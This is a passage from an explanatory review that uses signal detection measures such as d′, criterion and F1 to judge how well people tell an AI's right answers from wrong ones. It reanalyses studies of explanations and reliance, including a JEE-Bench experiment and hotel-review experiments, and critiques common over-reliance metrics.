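Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both sensitivity and readiness to accept. In their first experiment, 122 people read a language model's answers with its default explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, answering exam-style multiple-choice or trivia questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people greatly overestimated how likely the models were to be right. The AUC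 of their estimates was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.3. The models' internal probabilities for their answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones, or only the answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations raised people's confidence. The average AUC, which measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to AUC as if it did. This pattern in confidence ratings is equivalent to accepting more answers regardless of whether they are right. The models are old, and most participants lacked the expertise to check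 the exam questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that people discriminated better between right and wrong answers when the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure" for low, "I am sure" for high). People's AUC rose and their calibration error fell. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses in which wording and confidence happened to match, rather than testing it on a new group. The result makes sense in terms of the two curves, because matched wording gives evaluators a cue that differs between right and wrong answers.

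*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies a signal detection model to AI confidence scores. It shows that people can sometimes make better decisions with a less accurate AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones than with a more accurate AI whose confidence does not.

### The best threshold

No value of c is best in general. The best one depends on how often the AI is right and on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let C_R be the cost of rejecting a right answer and C_A the cost of accepting a wrong one, each measured against the correct decision. Consider all the answers that leave the same impression, x. Some of them are right and some are wrong. Accepting them is better when the expected loss from rejecting is larger than the expected loss from accepting:

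p × f_right(x) × C_R > (1 − p) × f_wrong(x) × C_A

where f_right(x) and f_wrong(x) are the heights of the two curves at x. Rearranging gives a rule for the ratio of the heights:

f_right(x) / f_wrong(x) > (1 − p)C_A / (pC_R)

For two normal curves of equal spread, centred at d′/2 and −d′/2, this ratio of heights is e raised to the power d′x. Taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

Best c = ln[(1 − p)C_A / (pC_R)] / d′

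On a graph, this is where the two curves cross after each is scaled by how common its answers are and how serious a mistake on them is. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of animals, finds the same crossing point by setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which the effects of the base rate and the payoffs on the best threshold cancelled out. People inspected simulated factory items, 60% of them intact and 40% defective. They gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. A wrong rejection therefore left them two points worse off than a correct decision, and a wrong acceptance left them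 three points worse off. Weighting these differences by how common each kind of item was gives 0.6 × 2 and 0.4 × 3. Both equal 1.2, so their ratio is 1 and the best threshold is at the midpoint.

When an AI is right 90% of the time and both mistakes cost the same, the ratio is 1/9. For an evaluator with a d′ of 1.1, the c that maximises pooled accuracy is ln(1/9)/1.1, or −2.0. At that threshold, the evaluator accepts 99.5% of right answers and 92.6% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they reject about seven wrong ones and five right ones. Their pooled accuracy is 90.3%, compared with 90% for accepting every answer unread.

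| AI accuracy | Cost of accepting a wrong answer, relative to rejecting a right one | d′ | Best c | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | −2.00 | 99.5% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 3 | 1.1 | −1.00 | 93.9% | 67.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 1.1 | 0 | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 2.5 | −0.88 | 98.3% | 35.5% |

In the last row, where d′ is 2.5 and both kinds of error are equally bad, the evaluator should catch almost two thirds of the mistakes, and pooled accuracy reaches 95%. An evaluator who discriminates poorly, by contrast, gains almost nothing from rejecting answers because so many of the rejected answers would be right.

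Paying people for pooled accuracy when the AI is highly accurate therefore rewards them for accepting nearly everything, so a very low c in such a study does not necessarily mean they were careless. Peh and colleagues define over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, which gives an already ambiguous term another meaning. By their definition, the evaluators in the second example do not over-rely, even with explanations, when the AI is 90% accurate and both kinds of error are equally bad, because their c of −1.08 is still too strict.

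### Judging the task and judging the advice

The d′ discussed so far is advice-level d′, which measures how well people's acceptance separates the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Many studies of people working with AI instead report task-level d′, which measures how well people's final verdicts separate the categories in the task. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the categories are fake and genuine, and a hit is a fake review that the person calls fake.

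*Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* explains that psychologists make a similar distinction between Type I decisions, about whether a signal is present, and Type II decisions, about whether the first decision was correct. Judging an AI's advice is like a Type II decision, except that the AI made the first decision.

The two kinds of d′ can be far apart. The AI in the hotel-review study was right 87% of the time. Suppose it makes mistakes equally often on fake and genuine reviews, and compare three invented evaluators:

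| Evaluator | Final verdicts correct | Task-level d′ | Advice-level d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every AI verdict | 87% | 2.25 | No discrimination (H = F = 100%) |
| Accepts a random 80% of AI verdicts and reverses the rest | 72% | 1.18 | 0 |
| Ignores the AI and judges unaided | 70% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The copier has the same high task-level d′ as the AI but cannot spot any of its mistakes. The person who accepts verdicts at random also does better at task level than the person who reads the reviews. The independent judge has the same d′ at both levels if their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, because the judge then agrees with 70% of the AI's right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones.

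In the actual study, the AI's help raised people's accuracy from 51.1% to 74.6%. If their mistakes were evenly split between misses and false alarms, task-level d′ rose from about 0.06 to about 1.3. Someone who accepted a random 83% of the AI's verdicts would have done as well, so the improvement alone is no evidence that people could tell good advice from bad. An explanation that only makes people follow an accurate AI more often will also raise task-level d′.

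Even people who use an AI perfectly may add little to it. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, some people had a d′ of 1 on their own and received red or green signals from a system with a d′ of 2.3. The best d′ they could achieve with the system was also about 2.3. To reach it, they would have contributed only 12% to their choices, measured as the proportion of uncertainty about those choices that remains once the system's signal is known. They actually contributed 46%, and the combined d′ was 2.0. They relied too much on their own judgment and did slightly worse than the system alone.

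*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports enough to compare both levels. In the study, 131 people sorted either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated, first alone and at least a day later with advice from a simulated AI that gave no explanations. Average task-level d′ rose from 0.95 to 1.83. Copying the advice, which was right about 80% of the time, would have given about 1.7, so the overall average doesn't rule out copying. It is more informative to split the trials by whether the advice was right. Task-level d′ was 2.46 when it was right and 0.28 when it was wrong, well below what people had managed unaided.

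However, these people did not simply copy the AI. They accepted 85.5% of right advice and 45.2% of wrong advice, which corresponds to an advice-level d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −0.5. Wrong advice harmed them, but they rejected more than half of it. Part of this acceptance is coincidence, since a person who reaches the AI's verdict independently also counts as accepting it.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) remove that coincidence by counting only cases in which the person's own judgement conflicts with the AI's verdict. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, people switched to the AI's verdict in 34% of such cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. These averages imply an advice-level d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds. The positive c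 is consistent with the negative c from Peters and Scharlau's acceptance rates, because those rates also count cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

Berger and colleagues then repeated the analysis for 16 conditions, most of them with explanations, covering more than 50,000 further decisions. They thought explanations might raise d′ and lower c, but found no clear overall pattern in either. However, the conditions were mixed. Three showed highlighted text or example reviews without an AI verdict, and one highlighted words at random, so the lack of a pattern is weak evidence about what good explanations can do.

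## One experiment read through several measures

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether a language model's explanations help people spot its wrong answers or just persuade them to accept whatever it answers. They compared four kinds of explanation and concluded that only the kind that gives reasons for and against the answer makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They published H and F for every condition, so we can check this conclusion against several measures, and it is stronger than their data support.

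### The experiment

The problems came from JEE-Bench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from India's competitive engineering entrance exam. One of them asks for an integral that takes several steps to solve. The researchers wanted evaluators who couldn't check the answers themselves, so they recruited people online who lacked expertise in these subjects. Each person saw eight problems with the AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and decided whether each answer was correct. Participants received $3, plus $0.25 for each correct judgement.

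There were five conditions of about 25 people each. One group saw only the AI's answer, and each of the others also saw one kind of text:

- **Reasoning trace:** the full working that the model produced before it answered.
- **Reasoning summary:** a version of that working that a separate model had condensed to under 250 words.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument of up to 250 words that the answer is correct. A model wrote it after receiving the problem and the answer, with the same instruction whether the answer was right or wrong.
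- **Two-sided explanation:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* had already tried this format in fact-checking, where it reduced people's over-reliance on the model.

The table gives the published acceptance rates and three summary scores. Accuracy is pooled, and false trust is the researchers' name for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The F1 scores are calculated from H and F. The last row shows the scores for someone who accepts every answer without reading it.

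| What people saw | H | F | Accuracy | False trust | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 56.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 63.1% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 60.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 65.5% |
| *Accepting everything* | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

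(The paper's main results list slightly different accuracies for some conditions. The ones here come from its appendix and agree with H and F.)

The reasoning trace does best on both accuracy and F1, though its accuracy is only 0.1 points higher than the two-sided explanation's. The two-sided explanation does best on false trust. It also beats the one-sided explanation on accuracy and false trust, but not on F1.

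### What accuracy rewards

Half the AI's answers were right, so people couldn't raise their pooled accuracy just by agreeing more, unlike in the used-car experiment. All four groups with explanations had higher accuracy, which suggests they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, if the difference is more than chance.

The ranking by pooled accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept the same H and F but the AI were right 90% of the time, pooled accuracy would be 71% with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones, the reverse of the order in the experiment. The two would be equal at an AI accuracy of about 64%.

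### What false trust rewards

False trust is easy to confuse with F. F is the share of wrong answers that people accept, while false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

False trust equals one minus precision, a standard measure in machine learning. In this experiment, false trust and F moved in opposite directions. People with one-sided explanations accepted more of the wrong answers than people who saw only the answer (58.0% against 54.2%). Their false trust was still lower (43.9% against 47.3%), because their acceptance of right answers had risen more. A reader who saw only the fall in false trust could easily believe that people had caught more of the AI's mistakes.

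False trust is still useful to anyone who has to act on accepted answers, because it is the chance that such an answer is wrong. But it depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) works through a case that corresponds to an evaluator who accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, 11% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only one answer in a thousand is right, more than 99% of the accepted ones are wrong, even though the evaluator's acceptance rates are the same. If the AI in the JEE-Bench experiment were right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust would be between 7% and 9% in all five conditions.

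The ranking of the conditions is more stable than the level. Writing false trust as odds (wrong accepted answers divided by right ones) separates the two influences:

Odds of false trust = [(1 − p)/p] × (F/H)

The first factor depends only on the AI and the second only on the evaluators, so two-sided explanations produce the lowest false trust of the five conditions at any AI accuracy, as long as H and F stay the same. *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts* (Hughes, Reed and McRoberts, 2020) uses H/F to compare crop disease forecasts because that ratio doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

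The measure's main weakness is that it ignores right answers that people reject. Someone who accepts only one answer out of 200, and happens to pick a right one, has no false trust. In the model with two normal curves, people can lower their false trust by becoming stricter about which answers they accept, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Why accepting everything wins on F1

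The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and H. In the JEE-Bench experiment, accepting every answer would have earned an F1 of 66.7%, more than any of the five groups achieved. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that this strategy is always the best one for someone who has no information about which answers are right. Suppose n answers include a right ones, and the person accepts k of them at random. On average, ka/n of the accepted answers are right, which gives:

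Expected F1 = 2(ka/n) / (a + k)

This increases with k no matter how few of the answers are right. If 100 of 200 answers are right, accepting half of the 200 at random gives 50%, and accepting all 200 gives 66.7%.

F1 also rewards lenience in people who can tell right answers from wrong ones. Lipton and colleagues show that someone with calibrated probability estimates maximises F1 by accepting every answer whose probability of being right is at least half the best F1 they can achieve. That threshold can never exceed 50%. An evaluator who discriminates as well as the reasoning-trace group could reach an F1 of about 68% by accepting every answer they consider at least 34% likely to be right. They would accept 93% of right answers and 81% of wrong ones, including many answers they think are probably wrong.

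F1 ignores correctly rejected cases, which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI judges, calls "a fatal flaw" where both kinds of mistake matter. F1 also rises with the share of the AI's answers that are right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) shows this by calculating several measures for 9,261 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, which correspond here to p, H and 1 − F. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same H and F would produce F1 scores of 73% to 83% instead of 56% to 66%, and accepting every answer would score 95%.

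Palod and colleagues report a related score, F0.5, which gives precision more weight because they consider accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one. This weighting helps because accepting every answer now scores 55.6%, below all four groups that saw explanations, though still above the group that saw only the answer (54.1%). But by the published rates, the reasoning trace (60.9%) and the two-sided explanation (60.6%) score about the same.

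### Sensitivity and readiness to accept

Palod and colleagues did not use d′ and c to compare the conditions, but both follow from the published H and F. The values below are calculated from each group's overall rates:

| What people saw | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.54 | −0.19 |
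| Reasoning summary | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Every group was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the normal model, even the highest d′, 0.57, corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.66. For people who saw only the answer, the AUC is 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

People had almost the same d′ with reasoning traces as with two-sided explanations, but their thresholds differed. If people who saw the trace had been as strict as people who saw the two-sided explanation (c = −0.19 instead of −0.39), they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, close to the actual rates with two-sided explanations (67.7% and 46.9%). The lower false trust with two-sided explanations therefore reflects stricter judgement rather than better discrimination.

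The best threshold in this experiment was a c of zero, because half the answers were right and both kinds of mistake cost $0.25. All five groups were more lenient than that, but this lowered their scores only slightly. With a c of zero, the reasoning-trace group would have scored about 61.3% instead of 60.5%.

The threshold matters more when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who see the reasoning trace reject 25 right ones and accept 54 wrong ones, while people who see the two-sided explanation reject 32 and accept 47. Both groups make 79 mistakes, so the two-sided explanation is better if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, and worse if it does less.

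### Do only two-sided explanations improve discrimination?

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". They write that only people who saw the two-sided explanation both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone.

Their own figures contradict this. With the reasoning summary, H was 66.0% instead of 60.4% and F was 51.0% instead of 54.2%, so people did better on both right and wrong answers. With the reasoning trace, H was 14.6 points higher and F was a negligible 0.2 points lower. Practically all the extra acceptance therefore went to right answers, which is hard to describe as persuasion regardless of correctness. Only the one-sided explanation partly fits that description, because it raised acceptance by 13.6 points on right answers and 3.8 points on wrong ones.

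The two-sided explanation did reduce acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 7.3 points, compared with 3.2 for the summary. Someone who only wants people to accept fewer of the AI's mistakes would choose it based on these figures.

The claim fails more clearly if improving discrimination means raising d′. People's d′ is higher with any of the four kinds of explanation than with the answer alone, and it is highest with the reasoning trace. Even the one-sided explanation raises d′ by 0.28, though it also makes people more lenient.

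Improving both conditional accuracies is a stricter standard than raising d′. An explanation that raises H and lowers F always raises d′, but d′ can also rise while people accept more wrong answers. The stricter standard suits a designer who can't otherwise change how readily people accept answers, because explanations that meet it increase pooled accuracy no matter how often the AI is right. A rise in d′ is enough if the designer can also change how readily people accept answers, for example by warning them how often the AI is wrong.

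### How much the data can support

All of these comparisons rest on about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones in each condition. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give a standard approximation for the sampling variance of d′:

Variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [N_right × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N_wrong × φ(z(F))²]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and N_right and N_wrong are the numbers of judgements on right and wrong answers. For the reasoning trace, the two terms are 0.0186 and 0.0158, so the standard error is about 0.19. The standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 0.26.

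| Comparison | Difference in d′ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation minus answer only | 0.38 | −0.13 to 0.89 |
| Reasoning trace minus answer only | 0.42 | −0.09 to 0.92 |
| Reasoning trace minus two-sided explanation | 0.04 | −0.48 to 0.55 |

All of these intervals include zero. The data are compatible with no benefit from either kind of text, and also with a large difference between them in either direction, so they don't show that the two are equally good. The difference in c between the reasoning trace and the two-sided explanation is also uncertain, at 0.20 with a standard error of 0.13. Even when all four explanation groups are combined, their d′ is only 0.32 higher than with the answer alone, with a standard error of about 0.20.

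Calculating d′ for each person would be too imprecise to help, because each person in the JEE-Bench experiment judged only four answers of each kind. In an example from *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021), an observer judges 14 cases of each kind and has a d′ of about 1.1 with either a neutral or a lenient threshold. Even with that many cases, the standard error of d′ is 0.50 with the neutral threshold and 0.61 with the lenient one.

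The real uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals indicate, because the formula treats every judgement as independent. Each person made eight, and a generally trusting person will tend to accept most of the answers. Four of the eight problems were also the same for everyone, two with right answers and two with wrong ones. Each of those two wrong answers accounts for a quarter of a condition's judgements on wrong answers. If one condition's text for one of them was unusually convincing and raised acceptance of that answer by 30 points, the condition's F would rise by 7.5 points, which is about as large as the entire advantage of the two-sided explanation over the answer alone.

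Palod and colleagues report two significant differences from a regression that allows for variation between people and between problems. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with two-sided explanations, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 73% higher with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones. However, the intervals around these estimates look too narrow. For the first comparison, the regression gives an odds ratio of 0.72, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.97. A simple calculation from the counts gives 0.74, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.11, and allowing for repeated judgements should normally widen that interval. The interval in the paper's own simple comparison of accuracy also includes no difference, running from 2.6 points in favour of the answer alone to 17.0 points in favour of two-sided explanations.

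### Familiar problems and helpful explanations

Before seeing the AI's answer, people stated whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with its answer alone, 63.6% with the reasoning trace and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they judged it correctly 46.7% of the time with the answer alone, 58.9% with the trace and 56.7% with the two-sided explanation. Explanations may therefore help people who can't check an answer and distract people who can. Some of these percentages probably rest on very few judgements, though (8 correct out of 13 would give 61.5%).

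People also rated whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time, the two-sided explanation 72.4%, the summary 64.0% and the trace 56.5%. The trace was rated helpful least often, although it had the highest d′.

The published percentages are detailed enough to recover H and F separately for texts that people found helpful and texts that they did not:

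| Text and rating | Judgements | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace, helpful | 113 | 89% | 84% | 0.20 |
| Reasoning trace, not helpful | 87 | 53% | 22% | 0.82 |
| Two-sided explanation, helpful | 139 | 73% | 45% | 0.72 |
| Two-sided explanation, not helpful | 53 | 52% | 50% | 0.05 |

When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. They caught far more mistakes when they found the trace unhelpful. With two-sided explanations, however, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the text helpful. One possible reason is that people find a trace helpful when it is easy to follow, even if the derivation is wrong, but find a two-sided explanation helpful when one side clearly has the better argument. But people gave these ratings after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because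 they had already accepted its conclusion. The groups are also small, and the standard errors of the four d′ values range from about 0.2 to 0.35.

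## Measures that use the evaluator's own first answer

H and F count every verdict that matches the AI's as acceptance, even if the evaluator reached it independently. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, imagine 20 cases, ten in which the AI is right and ten in which it is wrong. A person working alone also gets ten right, eight where the AI is right and two where it is wrong. If these are yes-or-no questions and the person ignores the AI, their verdicts still match eight of its right answers and eight of its wrong ones. H and F are then both 80%, so the person appears to accept most advice whether it is right or wrong.

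Many researchers ask evaluators for a first answer, show them the AI's answer, and then ask for a final one to see what the advice changed. Psychologists developed this procedure, the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from each other. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used it.

### Agreement, switching and weight on advice

The simplest measures track how far people move towards the AI. Besides the agreement rate, researchers report the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use weight on advice:

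Weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a person values a car at €10,000, the AI says €14,000 and the person settles on €13,000, the weight on advice is 0.75. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this ratio upside down.)

None of these measures can show whether people tell right answers from wrong ones, because none of them uses the correct answer. The weight is 0.75 whether the car is worth €14,000 or €10,000. Similarly, a person who switches only to right answers can have the same switch fraction as one who switches only to wrong ones.

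### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that do use the correct answer:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the first answer is wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person adopts the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the first answer is right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

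A perfect evaluator scores 100% on both. In an invented example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them.

| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | Correct final answers, no explanation | Correct final answers, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
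| All | | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Without explanations, relative AI reliance is 8/20, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 14/20, or 70%. With explanations, they are 60% and 50%.

On yes-or-no questions, relative AI reliance is H for the cases in which the person and the AI first disagree, and relative self-reliance is 1 − F for those cases. Without explanations, the person switched to the AI's answer in 40% of these cases when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. With explanations, those rates rose to 60% and 50%. Relative AI reliance therefore rose by 20 percentage points and relative self-reliance fell by 20, which is the pattern expected from blanket acceptance, since the person became no better at choosing when to switch.

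The sum of the two measures is therefore more informative than either alone. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will score about 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. The two scores add up to about 100% at any rate of random switching. The amount by which the sum exceeds 100% is the acceptance gap for the disagreements, which is ten points in both columns of the example.

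Explanations can improve discrimination even when they raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. If they raised a person's relative AI reliance from 40% to 70% and lowered relative self-reliance from 70% to 65%, the person would switch to far more right advice and only slightly more wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues were therefore too strict when they wrote in 2022 that a treatment with this pattern just increases over-reliance.

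In the 2023 paper, Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person's final accuracy is higher than both the AI's accuracy and their own first accuracy. Suppose people always keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. A person is then more accurate than the AI if they keep a right answer despite wrong advice more often than they reject right advice (14 times against 12 in the example without explanations). They also improve on their own first answers if they switch to right advice more often than they give up a right answer for wrong advice (8 times against 6). The paper's formula contains only the comparison with the AI, so a person could satisfy it and still do worse than they would have alone.

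### What two experiments found

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose each person's 16 reviews so that it was right on eight. Everyone gave a first answer and then saw the AI's verdict. Half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced that verdict.

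| | Right advice adopted (relative AI reliance) | Right first answer kept (relative self-reliance) | Right first answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.6% |

Without highlighting, people switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice (last column). This suggests that they were mostly keeping their first answers, although the researchers read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

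Highlighting raised relative AI reliance by 9.3 points, which is borderline significant (p = 0.05), and lowered relative self-reliance by 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply following the AI more often, since relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly, but a real fall can fail to reach significance. A better test is whether the sum of the two measures rose. It rose by 6.9 points, but the reported statistics imply a standard error of about six points if the two measures vary independently. The standard error would be smaller if the people who switch most score high on one measure and low on the other, which seems likely. The highlighting may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but these figures don't establish that.

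The accuracy results give somewhat stronger support. After seeing the advice, people with highlighting became 2.5 percentage points more accurate, while people without it became 1.6 points less accurate, and the difference between these changes was significant. However, the highlighting group had started 1.7 points lower, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without).

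In the same experiment, people who said they trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, a clearer case of blanket acceptance. The explanations don't appear to have caused this, because the highlighting had no detectable effect on trust.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found a similar pattern with example-based explanations. They asked 274 people to identify the species of bird in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. The AI was right on seven of the 12. One group saw only the AI's suggestion. A second group also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that had influenced the suggestion. A third saw the suggestion with the two training photographs that the AI had processed most similarly to the one being identified, and a fourth saw those photographs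 with highlighting on them.

| What people saw | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum minus 100% | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 29.9 | 7.2 points |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 16.8 | 4.1 points |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 28.3 | 7.3 points |
| Examples with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 23.1 | 5.5 points |

Compared with the suggestion alone, examples raised relative AI reliance by 7.9 points and lowered relative self-reliance by 9.5 points. People followed the AI more often but were no better at choosing when to follow it. The gain in accuracy was almost identical with and without examples, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this change.

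The evidence for the drop in relative self-reliance is stronger than the evidence for the rise in relative AI reliance. When Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw examples, relative self-reliance was somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 points lower than with the suggestion alone. The rise in relative AI reliance was significant only when compared with the highlighting group, or with the highlighting and suggestion-only groups combined. The researchers chose these comparisons after seeing the data.

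In a second part of the study, people looked at four new photographs and tried to predict the AI's suggestion from its explanation. When the AI was wrong and its explanation was good, people who saw examples predicted the suggestion correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighting. Examples made the AI's suggestions easier to predict but did not help people reject its mistakes. The prediction result comes from a single photograph, though, because each of the four had a different combination of AI correctness and explanation quality.

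Each person's scores are also based on very few decisions. People's first answers were right about 60% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, a typical person had about three photographs that counted towards each measure, so one decision could change a score by about 33 percentage points. Casolin and colleagues averaged individual scores instead of pooling all decisions, because pooling gives more weight to people who disagree with the AI more often. But some people had no photographs that counted towards a measure, and they were given a score of 50%, which moves the averages towards 50%.

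### Problems with relying on first answers

Both measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree at first, which is 60 of the 100 questions in the invented example. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because an observer can't tell whether a person who sticks with a shared answer is relying on the AI or on themselves. But ten of those questions are shared mistakes, which an evaluator is especially likely to miss because the AI seems to confirm them. If an explanation helped the person correct five of the ten, accuracy would rise from 72% to 77% and neither measure would change. Researchers who use these measures should therefore also report what happens to shared answers.

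The remaining cases are also unusual because they depend on how the person first answered. Relative AI reliance covers only questions the person first got wrong, and relative self-reliance covers only those they first got right, so the questions used for relative AI reliance are probably harder. Even when experts and novices take the same test, their scores are based on different questions, so a difference in scores may have little to do with how they treat advice.

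A first answer can also be right by luck. People in the hotel-review experiment were right about 55% of the time on their own. Someone who knew the answer to ten reviews in 100 and guessed the other 90 would get about the same score, and 45 of their 55 right answers would be lucky guesses. For such a person, relative self-reliance mostly measures how firmly they stick to guesses. Giving up a guess because an AI disagrees isn't obviously bad judgement, even when the guess was right.

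Asking for a first answer may also change how people treat the advice, because they may become attached to the answer they gave. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why so few people adopted correct advice in their experiment, and they cite earlier research in which answering first seemed to reduce over-reliance. Measured rates of switching may therefore underestimate how often people accept advice when they see the AI's answer straight away. Comparisons between two kinds of explanation are safer if both groups answer first, but an explanation may still have less effect on someone who has already committed to an answer.

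In many uses of AI, people never produce a first answer. A programmer who reviews a proposed code change doesn't usually write their own version first. The people in the JEE-Bench experiment judged answers to problems that most of them couldn't solve, so their first answers would have been guesses or blanks. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead predict the first answer with a model of how unaided people respond. This would avoid disturbing the evaluator, but the prediction would only be an estimate of what the evaluator would have said.

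### How practice varies

Researchers have not settled on one approach. Raees and Papangelis sort 22 studies into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take the "traditional" view, in which any wrong final answer that matches the AI's counts as over-reliance, whatever the person's first answer was. Another ten use the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two take the "dominance" view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on people's decisions helps or harms them.

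The three views give different names to the same behaviour:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
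| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
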